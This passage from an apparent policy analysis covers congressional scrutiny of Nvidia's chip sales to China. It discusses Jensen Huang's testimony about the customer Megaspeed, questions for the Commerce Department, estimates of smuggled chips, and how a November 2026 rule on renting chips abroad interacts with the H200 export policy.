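Huang could not tell the House committees either of those things, according to the majority's summary. He also did not know how many chips Megaspeed had bought, how much it had paid or whether it had subsidiaries. The Republicans counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", or about one every two and a half minutes, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Mast and Moolenaar accused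 him of "willful blindness" to his role in national security.

Huang might well not remember the subsidiaries of a customer that provided about 1 percent of revenue at a company as large as Nvidia. It is harder to understand why he would not have learned the reason for blocking that customer before testifying about it. He told the committees that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers. The committees had arranged to interview Teter the next day.

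The Republican summaries are partisan and need to be read with some care. On December 1 the majority wrote that Huang was not aware of Chinese intelligence agencies' interest in his technology. Three days later, in the guide it published with the transcript, the majority wrote only that he claimed not to recall whether he was aware of it.

He said he was not aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips and would defer to the government on such matters, which undercuts his 2025 assurance that the military would avoid them. Asked about Blackwell, he said selling it to China would be good for America. Such sales would go well beyond what the administration allows, and his answer suggests that Nvidia would have kept pressing to sell newer chips if the H200 sales had succeeded.

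Huang told senators that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its head of security would now report directly to him. He said he had not seen the company's place in geopolitics clearly enough "until recently". Washington had by then been restricting Nvidia's best chips for more than four years, so he was either admitting a serious oversight or not being very candid.

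### Questions for the Commerce Department

Legislators in both parties soon asked what the government had known. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer. He also asked for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS had sent since January 1, 2025. Meeks asked why the administration had not told Nvidia of its national security concerns, and why it had not carefully vetted the H200 applications and rejected them.

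The letters could shift much of the blame. BIS had used a letter to stop Nvidia's H20 sales to all of China in April 2025, so it could have stopped sales to one company in Singapore the same way. If it suspected Megaspeed and sent no letter, Huang's claim of ignorance becomes more believable and Lutnick has more to explain. Investigators may have had a reason to keep quiet, since a formal notice could have warned the people they were watching. But Nvidia already knew of their interest from the request for sales records.

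Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, focused on whether anyone had investigated properly. She reminded Huang that Trump claimed to have confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct. Huang said he could not recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about smuggling and that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records. His answers are compatible with the May 2025 request, which went to the company. The reported lack of evidence is reassuring only if someone looked for it. In her opening statement, according to the transcript published by Hendrix, Warren said one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that".

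Scott's opening statement, given two weeks after the rental rule took effect, was nearly as severe. He cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up work on their models, and he wanted that door "slammed shut".

Lutnick is due to testify to the committee on December 17. He had apparently told senators that he would not come, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, placed holds on two more of Trump's Commerce nominees in response. The committee then authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick fails to appear. Lutnick wrote on social media the same day that he would attend. Mast and Moolenaar are using the Huang transcript to press Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year.

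If the five-country licensing requirement had existed in 2023, BIS would have seen each Megaspeed order before the chips left. That might have stopped the purchases, but only if BIS had refused the orders. Commerce was suspicious enough to ask for sales records in May 2025, yet the new chip rule came 18 months later, from other departments.

### How many chips reached China without a licence

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. Researchers writing for CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked from press reports and other indirect evidence. The Financial Times, relying on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals, reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months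 after Washington restricted the H20. At $40,000 to $60,000 per chip, that is roughly 17,000 to 25,000 chips.

The Institute for Progress assumed in its 2026 forecasts that 4 percent of American AI chips would be smuggled to China. At the output it expected, that would equal 276,000 B300s, or about a million H200s by TPP. The 4 percent is a scenario assumption, not a measured rate.

Even the lower of these figures are large compared with licensed sales, since Nvidia had delivered perhaps 90,000 H200s to Chinese buyers under licence by late October 2026. If the central estimate for 2024 is about right, smugglers brought more chips into China that year than Nvidia legally sold there under the H200 policy in 2026, although many of the smuggled chips were probably somewhat weaker. Smuggled chips are also expensive, come without Nvidia's support and are hard to assemble into large clusters. Even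 with smuggling on that scale, Chinese companies were still asking for millions of legal chips, which weakens the argument that licensed sales make little difference because China can get chips anyway.

Even less is known about rented chips, because until November 2026 most operators did not have to report their Chinese customers to BIS. The INF Tech case shows that a small company could rent seven times the new threshold at one site, but not how common such deals were. ByteDance or Alibaba could afford far larger ones. Licence applications from existing data centres may give BIS its first good figures in early 2027.

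### A reversal of the sales policy?

The November rental rule does not legally change the H200 policy. The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers shipments from the United States to buyers in China, while the rental rule mainly affects chips in other countries. BIS has not withdrawn the existing H200 licences and could approve another application while enforcing the rental rule.

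The two could form a single policy of selling China older chips and denying it the newest ones. Chinese companies rented chips abroad largely because they could use Blackwells, which they were not allowed to buy. BIS said the rule would treat remote access more like physical shipments, and before November the difference was hard to defend. A Chinese company buying H200s had to accept a volume cap, laboratory tests and screening of its customers, while one renting stronger chips in Malaysia usually faced none of these.

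But if officials had wanted only to protect Blackwell, they could have exempted the chips they were willing to sell. Instead, they counted H200s towards the threshold too. That is odd on security grounds, because an operator in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer overnight, while US officials cannot recall an H200 once it is in Hangzhou. It also fits poorly with the dependence argument, because a Chinese developer who rents Nvidia chips keeps writing for CUDA just as a buyer does, and one who loses access to them has more reason to try Huawei.

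A simpler explanation is that the departments may never have agreed on how to fit the two policies together. Commerce favoured the H200 sales and did not write the November rule. A real reversal would require BIS to revoke the H200 licences or start refusing new applications, and by December 5 it had announced neither.

The immediate effect on Chinese developers was much the same as a reversal, because Nvidia had announced the end of its H200 shipments two days before the rental rule took effect. In one week they lost their main legal supply of new training chips and began to need permission to rent large numbers of them elsewhere.
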